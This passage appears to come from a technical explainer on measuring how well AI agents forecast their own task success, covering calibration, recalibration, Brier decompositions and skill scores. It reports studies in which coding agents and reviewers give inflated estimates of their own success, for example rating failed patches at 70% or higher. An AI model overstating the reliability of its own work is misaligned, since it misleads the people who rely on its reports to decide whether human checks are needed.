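Noise cannot explain the 30-point gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies in the 100 tasks. If the 60 forecasts of 90% had been reliable, their standard error would have been 3.9 percentage points, so the gap is nearly eight standard errors. For the 40 forecasts of 50%, the standard error would have been 7.9 points, so the gap is nearly four standard errors.

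These calculations treat every case as independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, point out that successive weather observations resemble each other, so even reliable forecasts fall further from the diagonal than they would if the observations were independent. The problem can be more extreme with AI agents. An agent that states its confidence at each of 30 steps in one attempt supplies 30 forecasts but only one outcome, because the whole attempt either succeeds or fails. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* acknowledges that some of its error ranges are too narrow for this reason.

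### Fitting a curve instead of choosing bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues address the problem of bins with a method called CORP, which determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that the event does not become less likely as the forecast rises, and it finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes.

Suppose a model makes ten forecasts at each of five probability levels, and its 70% forecasts succeed less often than its 60% forecasts. This breaks the assumption that success rates don't fall as forecast probabilities rise, so the method pools those two groups and gives both their combined success rate.

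| Forecast | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success rate | 20% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| CORP curve | 20% | 35% | 35% | 50% | 60% |

If the pooled rate had been lower than the rate to its left, the method would have pooled again, and kept pooling until no dips remained. The flat stretches of the final curve act as the bins. In the Niamey data, one flat stretch covered all of a leading European weather model's forecasts from about 40% to 81%, and rain followed 48% of them. Anyone who applies the method to the same data will get the same curve.

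CORP also measures miscalibration in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of bins. The measure is how much the average score would improve if we replaced each forecast with the curve's value at that forecast. For the 100 tasks, the curve passes through the observed rates of 60% and 20%. Replacing the forecasts with those rates would lower the Brier score from 0.298 to 0.208, so the miscalibration is 0.09. The European model's miscalibration at Niamey was 0.066.

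In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than ordinary binning in almost every setting. When the true curve was nearly flat, however, using a very small number of bins did slightly better. Some AI agents have nearly flat curves because they succeed about equally often whatever probability they forecast. Like binning, CORP does not remove sampling noise, so its diagrams still need bands that serve the same purpose as consistency bars.

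### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues examined the reliability of coding agents' forecasts on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

As in the login-service example, a separate agent running on the same model gave estimates before, during and after the work. Beforehand, it could read the task description and explore the code, but could not change or run anything. Afterwards, it could also inspect the finished patch, but still could not run the tests.

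After the work, the agents' stated chance of success averaged 73% for GPT, 61% for Claude and 77% for Gemini. GPT's success rate over 100 tasks was 38 percentage points below its mean forecast. Noise cannot explain a gap this large, because if the forecasts had been reliable and the tasks independent, the success rate would have had a standard error of at most 4.4 points. Other agents have also been overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three other ways of prompting agents for their confidence, and all of them produced reliability curves well below the diagonal.

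Kaddour and colleagues also tried a different prompt for the review after the work. Instead of asking whether the patch was correct, it told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The ECE for each kind of forecast was as follows:

| Model | Before the work | After the work | After the work, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
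| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Kaddour and colleagues describe the models' estimates as less well calibrated after seeing the patch than before, but the ECE supports this only for GPT. Claude's ECE barely changed, and Gemini's improved, mainly because its earlier forecasts averaged 99% and had almost no room to rise. It is safer to conclude that all three models were still overconfident after seeing the patch.

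The researchers suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and noted that it might not find the exact name of an internal setting. After seeing a reasonable-looking patch, the reviewing agent put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

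The errors also tended towards overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%. A high forecast was therefore a poor reason to skip a human check.

The models' overconfidence does not seem to come from a preference for their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 percentage points higher than its own. The estimates were too high for every combination of rater and patch author.

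### What looking for bugs adds

Each model had its lowest expected calibration error (ECE) when it looked for bugs. This cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. One patch that failed had made a small, sensible-looking addition to a book database's search code. An ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of the results, and it estimated 25%.

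A lower ECE does not by itself show that reviewers are noticing more bugs. These models succeeded at about a third of the tasks or fewer but forecast much higher rates, so almost anything that lowered their forecasts would have improved their ECE. In the 100-task example, subtracting 30 percentage points from every forecast would make the model perfectly reliable without adding any information about any task.

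To separate these explanations, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates for patches that passed and for patches that failed. If the prompt only makes the reviewer's estimates more pessimistic, both should fall by about the same amount, but if it helps the reviewer find real faults, the estimates for failed patches should fall further.

| Model | Average drop for patches that passed | Average drop for patches that failed | *p*-value for the difference |
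|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The prompt seems to have lowered every estimate for GPT without adding information. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that it did add information for Claude and Gemini. The pattern fits that conclusion, but only 27 of Claude's patches and 22 of Gemini's had passed, so chance could plausibly have produced either difference.

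### Correcting forecasts with past outcomes

If a prompt only lowers every estimate, simple arithmetic can achieve the same result with less effort. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency at which past events given that probability occurred. The Met Office suggests using its diagrams this way, so a reader would treat a forecast of 65% as roughly 55%. The curve in a CORP diagram can serve as a conversion table, a method machine-learning researchers call isotonic regression.

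Another common method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*. It converts a probability *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by *a*, adds *b*, and converts the result back to a probability. For the 100 tasks, the best fit is *a* = 0.82 and *b* = −1.39, which turns 90% into 60% and 50% into 20%. The curve also adjusts probabilities that the model has not given before, so a forecast of 70% would become about 33%.

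A simpler method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a single number without adding a constant. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this method cannot shift forecasts as *b* does. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 50% whatever the divisor, and no forecast above 50% can fall below it. This is a serious limitation when a model is usually confident but wrong.

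Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the estimates GPT made after the work from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-hunting prompt gave an ECE of 0.30. They do not say whether they tested the correction on tasks they had not used to fit it. If they used the same tasks for both, 0.01 probably understates the error on new tasks.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) provides better evidence, because it fitted corrections to one half of a set of factual questions and tested them on the other. On PopQA, a set of obscure trivia questions, the stated confidence of Llama 3.2 3B had an ECE of 0.568. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.302 and Platt scaling to 0.008. After Platt scaling, the ECE was at most 0.04 in all four of the study's comparisons. The models were rating answers rather than forecasting their performance on tasks, but the correction uses only the stated confidence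 and the outcomes, so it should work the same way for forecasts.

The correction may not require much data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) studied confidence scores for answers to mathematics problems, computed from the probabilities that models assign to their own words. About 50 problems with known results were enough to improve reliability substantially. Fewer examples were enough for harder problems, because a small random sample of easy ones contains few of the confident mistakes that reveal overconfidence.

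Training can also make the model state better probabilities in the first place. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewarded a small Qwen2.5 agent according to how well its stated confidence matched the outcomes of simulated household tasks. The agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed the tasks as often as before. Recalibration takes much less computation and also works on models that the user cannot retrain.

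### When recalibration fails

Recalibration cannot add information that the forecasts lack. If it keeps the forecasts in the same order, the AUROC does not change. Nearly all the forecasts Gemini made before starting work were close to 100%, so the best recalibration would change almost every one to about 22%. The recalibrated forecasts would be reliable, but they would be little more informative about any particular task than Gemini's overall success rate.

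Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, found this outcome with four small coding models. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the pieces of code it wrote. On a set of 1,140 programming tasks, CodeLlama's average confidence, used as a forecast of success, had a very poor Brier score of 0.856. Platt scaling, tested on programs left out of the fitting, improved the score to 0.061. But CodeLlama solved only 6.5% of the tasks, and forecasting 6.5% for every task would also have scored 0.061. The scaling removed nearly all of the overconfidence, but the corrected forecasts barely distinguished the tasks CodeLlama would solve from those it would not.

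Recalibration can also do harm when the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose a model's 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time on hard tasks, and we learn a correction that lowers them to 60%. On easy tasks where its 90% forecasts are already accurate, the same correction would make them 30 percentage points too low. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found this kind of effect with Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 35% of the problems in a hard collection and 82% of those in an easier one. A Platt correction learned on the hard problems raised the ECE on the easy ones by 0.21, while one learned on the easy problems lowered the ECE on the hard ones by 0.08. A correction fitted to a Qwen model's answers did more harm, raising Llama's ECE on the easy problems by 0.66.

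*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports the most systematic test of such transfers. It studied models that grade other models' answers and state the probability that each answer is correct, across eight types of task including school mathematics, summarisation and coding. For eight small grading models, the researchers fitted a correction on one type of task and applied it to another, making 448 transfers in all. Platt scaling worsened the Brier score in 34% of these transfers. When it was fitted instead to 16 graded examples from the new type of task, the figure fell to 12%. Temperature scaling fitted to the same 16 examples worsened the score in 9%. For four somewhat stronger grading models, whose original probabilities were better, Platt scaling fitted on another type of task worsened the score in 55% of transfers.

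Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee detecting these failures without new outcomes or further assumptions. Suppose a model gives the same forecast for every new task. The forecasts would look identical whether it succeeds at 25% of the tasks or 75%, so any single number we substitute for them will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

Checking that the overall success rate has stayed the same can also miss a loss of calibration. Suppose a model gives half its tasks a 25% chance of success and the other half a 75% chance, and succeeds at those rates. If, on a new type of task, it succeeds at 75% of the tasks it rates at 25% and at 25% of those it rates at 75%, its overall success rate is still 50%, but its ECE has risen from zero to 0.50.

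An update to the model can have a similar effect, even if the tasks stay the same. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared versions of DeepSeek-Coder before and after training to follow instructions. Before this training, the model was slightly more confident in programs that failed than in programs that worked, with an AUROC of 0.44. Afterwards it was slightly more confident in programs that worked, with an AUROC of 0.57. A conversion fitted to the earlier version would therefore have been wrong about which of the later version's programs were more likely to work. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend rechecking confidence against outcomes after every update.

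## Whether forecasts separate one outcome from the other

A forecaster can be perfectly reliable without indicating which tasks will succeed. In the 100-task example, forecasting the base rate of 44% for every task would give an ECE of zero, but the successes and failures would get the same forecast. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the base rate is always a reliable forecast, but that most people would agree it is not very informative.

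Reliability alone can favour the less useful of two forecasters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes two hypothetical agents that review code. The first gives every submission a 70% chance of being correct, while the second gives 95% to the correct submissions and 30% to the incorrect ones. If 70% of the submissions are correct, the first agent has an ECE of zero. The second has an ECE of 0.125, because its forecasts would have had to be 100% and 0% to match the outcomes. Yet the second agent's forecasts distinguish every correct submission from the incorrect ones, and its Brier score is better, at 0.029 compared with 0.21.

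### Measuring resolution

What the constant forecaster lacks is resolution, which measures how far observed frequencies differ between cases given different forecasts. The formula is

resolution = Σ (*n*_k / *N*) × (*o*_k − *ō*)².

Here *N* is the total number of cases, and *n*_k is the number that received the *k*-th forecast value. *o*_k is the success rate among those cases, and *ō* is the base rate.

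In the 100-task example, the 60 tasks with a forecast of 90% had a success rate of 60%, which is 16 percentage points above the base rate. The 40 tasks with a forecast of 50% had a success rate of 20%, which is 24 points below it. The resolution is therefore 0.6 × 0.16² + 0.4 × 0.24² = 0.0384.

A forecaster that gives every task the same probability has only one group, whose success rate is the base rate, so its resolution is zero. Resolution is highest when each group contains only successes or only failures. That maximum is *ō*(1 − *ō*), or 0.2464 for these tasks, and the model in the example achieves about 16% of it.

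The formula uses the stated probabilities only to group the cases. If the model had given 30% and 10% instead of 90% and 50%, its resolution would have been the same.

### Splitting the Brier score into three terms

The Brier score depends on both reliability and resolution. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, showed how to separate them:

Brier score = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty.

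To see why, take all the cases that received the same forecast *f*, and suppose that a share *o* of them succeeded. The expected-loss formula for the Brier score works here too, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. The average squared error in the group is

(*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the cases is the reliability term. The other part, *o*(1 − *o*), is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The variance of all the outcomes is *ō*(1 − *ō*), the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula. It equals the average variance within groups plus the resolution, which is the variance of the success rates between groups. So the average of *o*(1 − *o*) is uncertainty minus resolution, and adding the reliability term gives the formula.

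A small reliability term is good, and a perfectly reliable forecaster has a term of zero. The name easily misleads, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses the clearer name "miscalibration". Higher resolution, by contrast, lowers the Brier score and is therefore good.

Both groups in the 100-task example were 30 points too high, so the reliability term is 0.3² = 0.090. The uncertainty is 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464. The Brier score is therefore

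0.090 − 0.0384 + 0.2464 = 0.298.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert obtains the same terms by comparing three sets of forecasts. The model's own forecasts score 0.298. Recalibrating them to the observed rates of 60% and 20% lowers the score by 0.090, to 0.208, and this reduction is the reliability term. A constant forecast of 44% scores 0.2464, which is the uncertainty term. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.0384 lower than the constant forecast, and this difference is the resolution term.

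The model's forecasts, as stated, are worse than saying 44% every time. The model loses more through overconfidence than it gains by giving higher forecasts to the tasks it is more likely to solve. Recalibration is a simple correction that makes the forecasts better than the constant 44%, but an engineer who saw only the score of 0.298 might discard them. The corrected score on new tasks would probably be somewhat worse than 0.208, because the correction uses observed rates from the same 100 tasks.

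The terms can also show that the forecaster with the worse Brier score separates the outcomes better. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared daily forecasts of solar flares, for which the uncertainty was 0.211. Forecasts from Trinity College Dublin had a worse Brier score (0.193) than those from the Korean Space Weather Agency (0.184). The Dublin forecasts were less well calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.034 compared with 0.007, but their resolution was higher, at 0.052 compared with 0.035. Recalibrating both sets to the observed frequencies would have given Brier scores of 0.159 for Dublin and 0.176 for the Korean agency.

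The uncertainty term depends only on the base rate, so despite its name it doesn't measure how unpredictable the tasks are. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give an example with two equally common kinds of case, where the event happens 90% of the time in one kind and 10% of the time in the other. A constant forecast of 50% is perfectly reliable and has a Brier score of 0.25, all of it from the uncertainty term. A forecaster who could tell the two kinds apart would score 0.09, and recalibrating the constant forecast can't close this gap of 0.16.

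### Resolution, AUROC and sharpness

Resolution and AUROC both measure how well forecasts separate successes from failures, and neither depends on whether the stated probabilities are accurate, but they can give opposite results. If a model forecasts a 0% chance of success for every task it goes on to solve and 100% for every task it goes on to fail, its AUROC is 0, the worst possible value. Its resolution is still the highest possible, because the tasks in one forecast group all succeed and those in the other all fail. A user could predict every outcome correctly from these forecasts, but only by knowing to reverse them.

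CORP, the curve-fitting method from the discussion of reliability diagrams, gives a version of resolution that does not reward reversed forecasts. Its curve can't slope downwards, so for this model it would be flat at the base rate, and the resolution would be zero.

The two measures also respond differently to the base rate. AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are distributed among the successes and among the failures, so it does not change if failures become more common by the same factor at every forecast level. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) places AUROC in a family of measures with this property, which does not include the Brier score. If the 100-task example had ten times as many failures at each forecast level, the AUROC would still be 0.69, but the resolution would fall from 0.0384 to 0.0028. A model's resolution may therefore be much lower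 on hard tasks than on moderately difficult ones, even if its AUROC is the same on both.

AUROC is more convenient than resolution for comparing sets of tasks with different success rates. However, resolution is in the same units as the Brier score, so it shows how much the forecasts could improve on the base rate after recalibration.

Forecasts are sharp if they are close to 0% or 100%, whatever happens afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of about 99% before its coding tasks were very sharp, but they had hardly any resolution because they were nearly all the same. If forecasts are perfectly reliable, the spread of the forecasts matches the spread of the success rates, so more spread means more resolution. Without reliability, a model can make its forecasts sharper just by exaggerating them.

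Some researchers use "sharpness" differently, so readers need to check which quantity a reported value measures. Bröcker mentions "sharpness term" as another name for resolution. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses sharpness to mean the average variance of the outcomes within groups. By that definition, sharpness would be 0.208 for the 100 tasks, and lower values are better.

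### What binning does to the terms

Murphy's formula is exact if all cases in a group have the same forecast. If researchers bin similar forecasts together, the three terms may not add up to the Brier score.

If we put all 100 tasks into one bin, the mean forecast is 74% and the success rate is 44%, so the reliability term is still 0.090. The resolution falls to zero because there is only one group. The terms add up to 0.090 − 0 + 0.2464 = 0.3364, although the Brier score of the unchanged forecasts is still 0.298. Siegert explains that the binned terms describe a different set of forecasts, in which the bin average replaces each original forecast. Here, that means forecasting 74% for every task, which would have scored 0.3364.

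Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that two more terms make the decomposition equal the Brier score exactly. The first adds the variance of the forecasts within the bins, and the second subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes. The covariance measures the extent to which higher forecasts within a bin go with success. In the one-bin example, the variance is 0.0384 and twice the covariance is 0.0768, so the score is 0.3364 + 0.0384 − 0.0768 = 0.298.

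The error can be large with few bins. Using 4,928 pairs of forecasts and outcomes for Pacific sea surface temperatures, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three usual terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25%. They suggest adding the two extra terms to the resolution. This made the resolution much less sensitive to the number of bins.

Using very many bins, by contrast, can inflate the resolution. If every forecast has its own bin, each bin's success rate is either 0% or 100%, so the resolution reaches its maximum even if the forecasts are random. Even with ten bins, sorting the 100 tasks at random into equal groups would give an expected resolution of about 0.022, more than half of the 0.0384 in the example. A small positive resolution from an experiment of this size is therefore weak evidence that a model's forecasts distinguish its likely successes from its likely failures.

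CORP's terms always add up exactly to the score. For the 100 tasks, they equal Murphy's terms because the success rate rose with the forecast.

### Other proper scores

The same separation works for other proper scores. One common choice is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. For the 100 tasks, the two scores compare as follows:

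| Forecasts or term | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as stated (90% and 50%) | 0.298 | 0.868 |
| Recalibrated forecasts (60% and 20%) | 0.208 | 0.604 |
| Constant forecast (44%), which gives the uncertainty | 0.246 | 0.686 |
| Reliability term | 0.090 | 0.264 |
| Resolution | 0.038 | 0.082 |

Both scores put the forecasts in the same order. The stated forecasts lose to the constant, and the recalibrated ones beat it.

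Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score splits in this way, including scores for events with more than two possible outcomes. The reliability term is the expected loss from using the stated probabilities instead of the true frequencies of the outcomes given each forecast. Resolution is the expected loss from using the base rate instead of those frequencies. Neither term can be negative under a proper score, because no other forecast has a better expected score than the true frequencies.

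He also shows that a better-informed forecaster has at least as much resolution under any of these scores. He counts forecaster A as better informed than forecaster B if someone who had only A's predictions could use them, adding random noise if necessary, to produce predictions with the same statistical relation to the outcomes as B's. For example, a forecaster can't gain resolution by rounding every percentage to "likely" or "unlikely", since anyone with the original percentages could do the same rounding.

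Different scores can still rank two forecasters differently. The Korean agency's solar flare forecasts beat Dublin's on the Brier score, but the agency's logarithmic score was infinite, compared with 0.587 for Dublin, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred. Dimitriadis and colleagues also extend CORP to all proper scores, and in the logarithmic version Dublin's resolution was again higher, at 0.128 compared with 0.085.

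### What models' confidence can separate

Most studies that measure resolution in language models look at confidence in finished answers rather than forecasts. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two reasoning models answer factual questions and state their confidence. They also trained a probe on each model's activations at the point between its reasoning and its answer.

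For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the results were as follows:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| Stated confidence after recalibration | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 |
| Probe | 0.014 | 0.948 | 0.080 |

Recalibration made the stated confidence about as reliable as the probe but did not change its AUROC. The remaining 0.048 difference in Brier score must therefore come almost entirely from resolution. The model's activations contained information about its chances that was missing from its stated confidence.

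The probe's high AUROC also depends on which cases are compared. When Xi and colleagues compared only different answers to the same question, the AUROC fell to 0.650. The probe was mostly detecting which questions the model could answer, and was much worse at detecting which of several attempts at the same question had succeeded. Differences between questions are more relevant to a forecast made before an attempt.

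Asking models about something other than confidence may also help. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Confidence*) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate several aspects of their own performance from 1 to 10. One aspect was how much effort the task had required, and the study treated low effort as a sign of success. Averaged across models, effort ratings had the highest resolution and the lowest calibration error. Confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but a much higher calibration error.

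To calculate calibration errors, the researchers had to convert the models' effort ratings into probabilities, and a different conversion could have changed the errors without changing the resolution. The models also rated how pleasant each task was, and these ratings had a low calibration error too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute this to the ratings staying close to their average, much as the constant forecaster stays at the base rate.

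In another test, the models considered effort and ability before deciding whether to answer. This made the advance ratings of Gemini 3.0 Flash and the open models more informative, so the benefit extends beyond ratings of finished answers. However, the models rarely used their advance ratings to decline questions they were likely to get wrong.

### Stated confidence against agreement

Some of the clearest evidence that ECE can favour the wrong signal comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. For 842 questions, they could compare the model's stated confidence, a probe's prediction and the agreement among ten sampled answers. The base rate of correct answers was 28.15%. With ten bins, the results were:

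| Signal | ECE | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence and a better Brier score, but someone choosing by ECE would pick stated confidence. Compared with stated confidence, agreement's larger reliability term worsened its Brier score by about 0.006, while its higher resolution improved it by about 0.032. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that agreement had a worse ECE because ten samples give only a coarse measure, with the answers often nearly all the same or widely split.

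The terms in the table do not add up to the Brier scores. The uncertainty term is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023, so for stated confidence the sum is 0.0017 − 0.0316 + 0.2023 = 0.1724, slightly above the reported 0.1713. Rounding error is too small to explain the difference. The likely cause is binning, because the higher forecasts within a bin tend to be for correct answers. For agreement, the difference is only about 0.0001.

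Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the models' stated confidence before measuring its ECE, so the low ECE does not mean that these models were well calibrated when they answered. They did this separately for each combination of model and question set, and they appear to have done the same for the other signals. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 50%. It stayed near the base rate, which kept its ECE low but limited how well it could separate right answers from wrong ones.

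This recalibration probably also added some resolution. Even if we replaced every signal with the model's overall accuracy on that set of questions, those numbers would still separate easy sets from hard ones when we pooled the 842 questions. In the full test data, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to such differences in difficulty. The 0.0316 may therefore overstate how well the models' own ratings separated right answers from wrong ones.

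If all three signals had this advantage, it can't explain why agreement did better than stated confidence. But the comparison covers only ten of the study's 30 combinations. Measuring agreement also takes about ten times as much computation and requires the model to answer the question repeatedly. A coding agent would have to attempt the whole task several times before anyone had a forecast of whether it would succeed.

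## Whether forecasts beat a simple rule, including for rare events

In the 100-task example, a constant forecast of 44% had a better Brier score than the model's own forecasts. Every self-forecast is open to this kind of comparison, because a rule that ignores the details of the task takes almost no effort to apply. Meteorologists have known that the comparison can be awkward since 1884, when Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado-forecasting experiment.

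Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts the episode. From March to May, Finley forecast whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts, usually over the next eight hours. The results were as follows:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of the 2,803 cases, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right in 98.2% of cases. That rule would have missed the 28 tornadoes Finley correctly forecast, but avoided his 72 false alarms.

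Finley's forecasts were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. The share of correct forecasts doesn't show this because in nearly all cases there was no tornado.

Finley's critics proposed measures that give the rule no credit. Gilbert divided the number of hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. He then corrected this ratio for the roughly two hits that 100 tornado forecasts issued at random would have produced. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had raised a false alarm (2.6%).

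| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Gilbert's ratio | 0.228 | 0 |
| Gilbert's ratio, corrected for chance | 0.216 | 0 |
| Peirce's difference | 0.523 | 0 |

Finley beat the rule on each of the last three measures, but they give different estimates of how well he did, so the four counts are worth publishing alongside any summary of them.

### Skill scores

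For probability forecasts, the usual way to make the comparison is a skill score:

skill = 1 − *S*/*S*_ref.

*S* is the forecaster's score and *S*_ref is the score of the reference forecast, on a scale where 0 is perfect. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who matches the reference has a skill of 0. Negative skill means the reference did better.

If the score is the Brier score and the reference always forecasts the base rate, *S*_ref is the uncertainty term from the decomposition. Substituting the decomposition for *S* gives

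skill = (resolution − reliability term) / uncertainty.

Forecasts beat the base rate only if their resolution is larger than their reliability term. For the 100 tasks, the stated forecasts have a skill of (0.0384 − 0.090)/0.2464 = −0.21. Recalibration removes the reliability term and raises the skill to 0.0384/0.2464 = +0.16.

Finley's forecasts show the same pattern. Their Brier skill against the base rate is −0.90 if we read "tornado" as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, but +0.14 if we read them as 28% and 0.9%. Finley also scored 0.142 on a measure that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed in 1885. This matches the +0.14 because, for forecasts with only two values, Doolittle's measure equals resolution divided by uncertainty.

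### Choosing the reference forecast

A skill score means little unless we know the reference. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, list three common choices: random forecasts, the base rate, and persistence, which forecasts that current conditions will continue. Suppose the reference forecasts 100% for 44 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random, and 0% for the rest. Its expected Brier score is 0.493, so the model's stated forecasts have a skill of +0.40 against it, but −0.21 against the base rate.

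Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper score cannot give every uninformative forecast the same expected value if it is an average of separate scores for each forecast. They suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformative forecast. Under the Brier score, the best constant forecast is the base rate.

The base rate can come from earlier cases or from the test cases. Taking it from the test cases gives the reference forecast an advantage, because nobody knows their success rate until the test is over.

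Suppose the model had succeeded at 60% of earlier tasks. A reference forecast of 60% would score 0.272 on the 100 new tasks, compared with 0.2464 for a reference of 44%, the success rate on those tasks. Because the 60% reference is less accurate, the skill of the stated forecasts rises from −0.21 to −0.10, and forecasts of 60% and 20% would have a skill of +0.24 instead of +0.16. H. H. Clayton argued for using historical rates in 1889. Murphy agrees that a reference based on the test sample understates skill, because forecasters get no credit for noticing that the event has become more or less common.

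Using an old base rate has the opposite drawback. If the new tasks are much harder, a model could gain skill just by lowering all its forecasts, even if it could not predict which tasks it would solve. Reporting skill against both references separates the ability to predict the overall success rate from the ability to predict which tasks the model will solve.

The choice of reference also affects whether the skill score is proper. If *S*_ref is fixed in advance, a forecaster maximises expected skill by minimising the expected Brier score, which means reporting honestly. But *S*_ref depends on the outcomes when it is calculated from the test sample's own base rate, and honest reporting may then no longer maximise expected skill.

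Suppose a model's estimates of its chances of solving four tasks are 0%, 0%, 100% and 50%, and the first three are certain. If it solves the last task, its success rate is 50% and *S*_ref is 0.25. If it fails, its success rate is 25% and *S*_ref is 0.1875. Because the score divides the forecast error by *S*_ref, an error counts for more if the model fails, so the model gets the best expected score by reporting 43% for the last task instead of 50%.

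The distortion shrinks quickly as the test grows. If there were 99 other tasks and the model knew that it would solve 25 of them, its best report would be 49.4%. The distortion is negligible when describing results on a large test, but the plain Brier score is safer for a training reward, which may be calculated on small batches.

### A benchmark with simple rules built in

The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues compares models' answers about their own behaviour against simple rules. It applies nine types of question to mathematics problems, coding tasks, potentially harmful requests and questions that test for social bias.

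| Question | Form of answer | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Will this edit to the prompt change your answer? | Yes or no | Most common outcome |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | Choice | Most common outcome |
| Which part of the prompt, if removed, would most affect your output? | Choice | Most common outcome |
| How likely is this edit to change your output? | Probability | Average outcome |
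| How likely are you to answer correctly? | Probability | Average outcome |
| How confident did you say you were earlier? | Probability | Average outcome |
| How likely is a given feature to appear in your output? | Probability | Average outcome |
| What will your full output be? | Text | Zero |
| What edit would change your answer? | Text | Zero |

One test checked whether models know which part of a prompt matters. Researchers asked Opus 4.7 how many hours two people would need for a jigsaw puzzle, and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five trials. Removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five answers, while removing the instruction to give a smaller number changed none. When asked which removal would matter most, the model chose the instruction to give a smaller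 number.

The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Zeng and colleagues use a case much like Finley's to explain why the scores need a reference for comparison. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of examples, the model can score 0.95 by always predicting "no change", even if it can't tell which edits matter.

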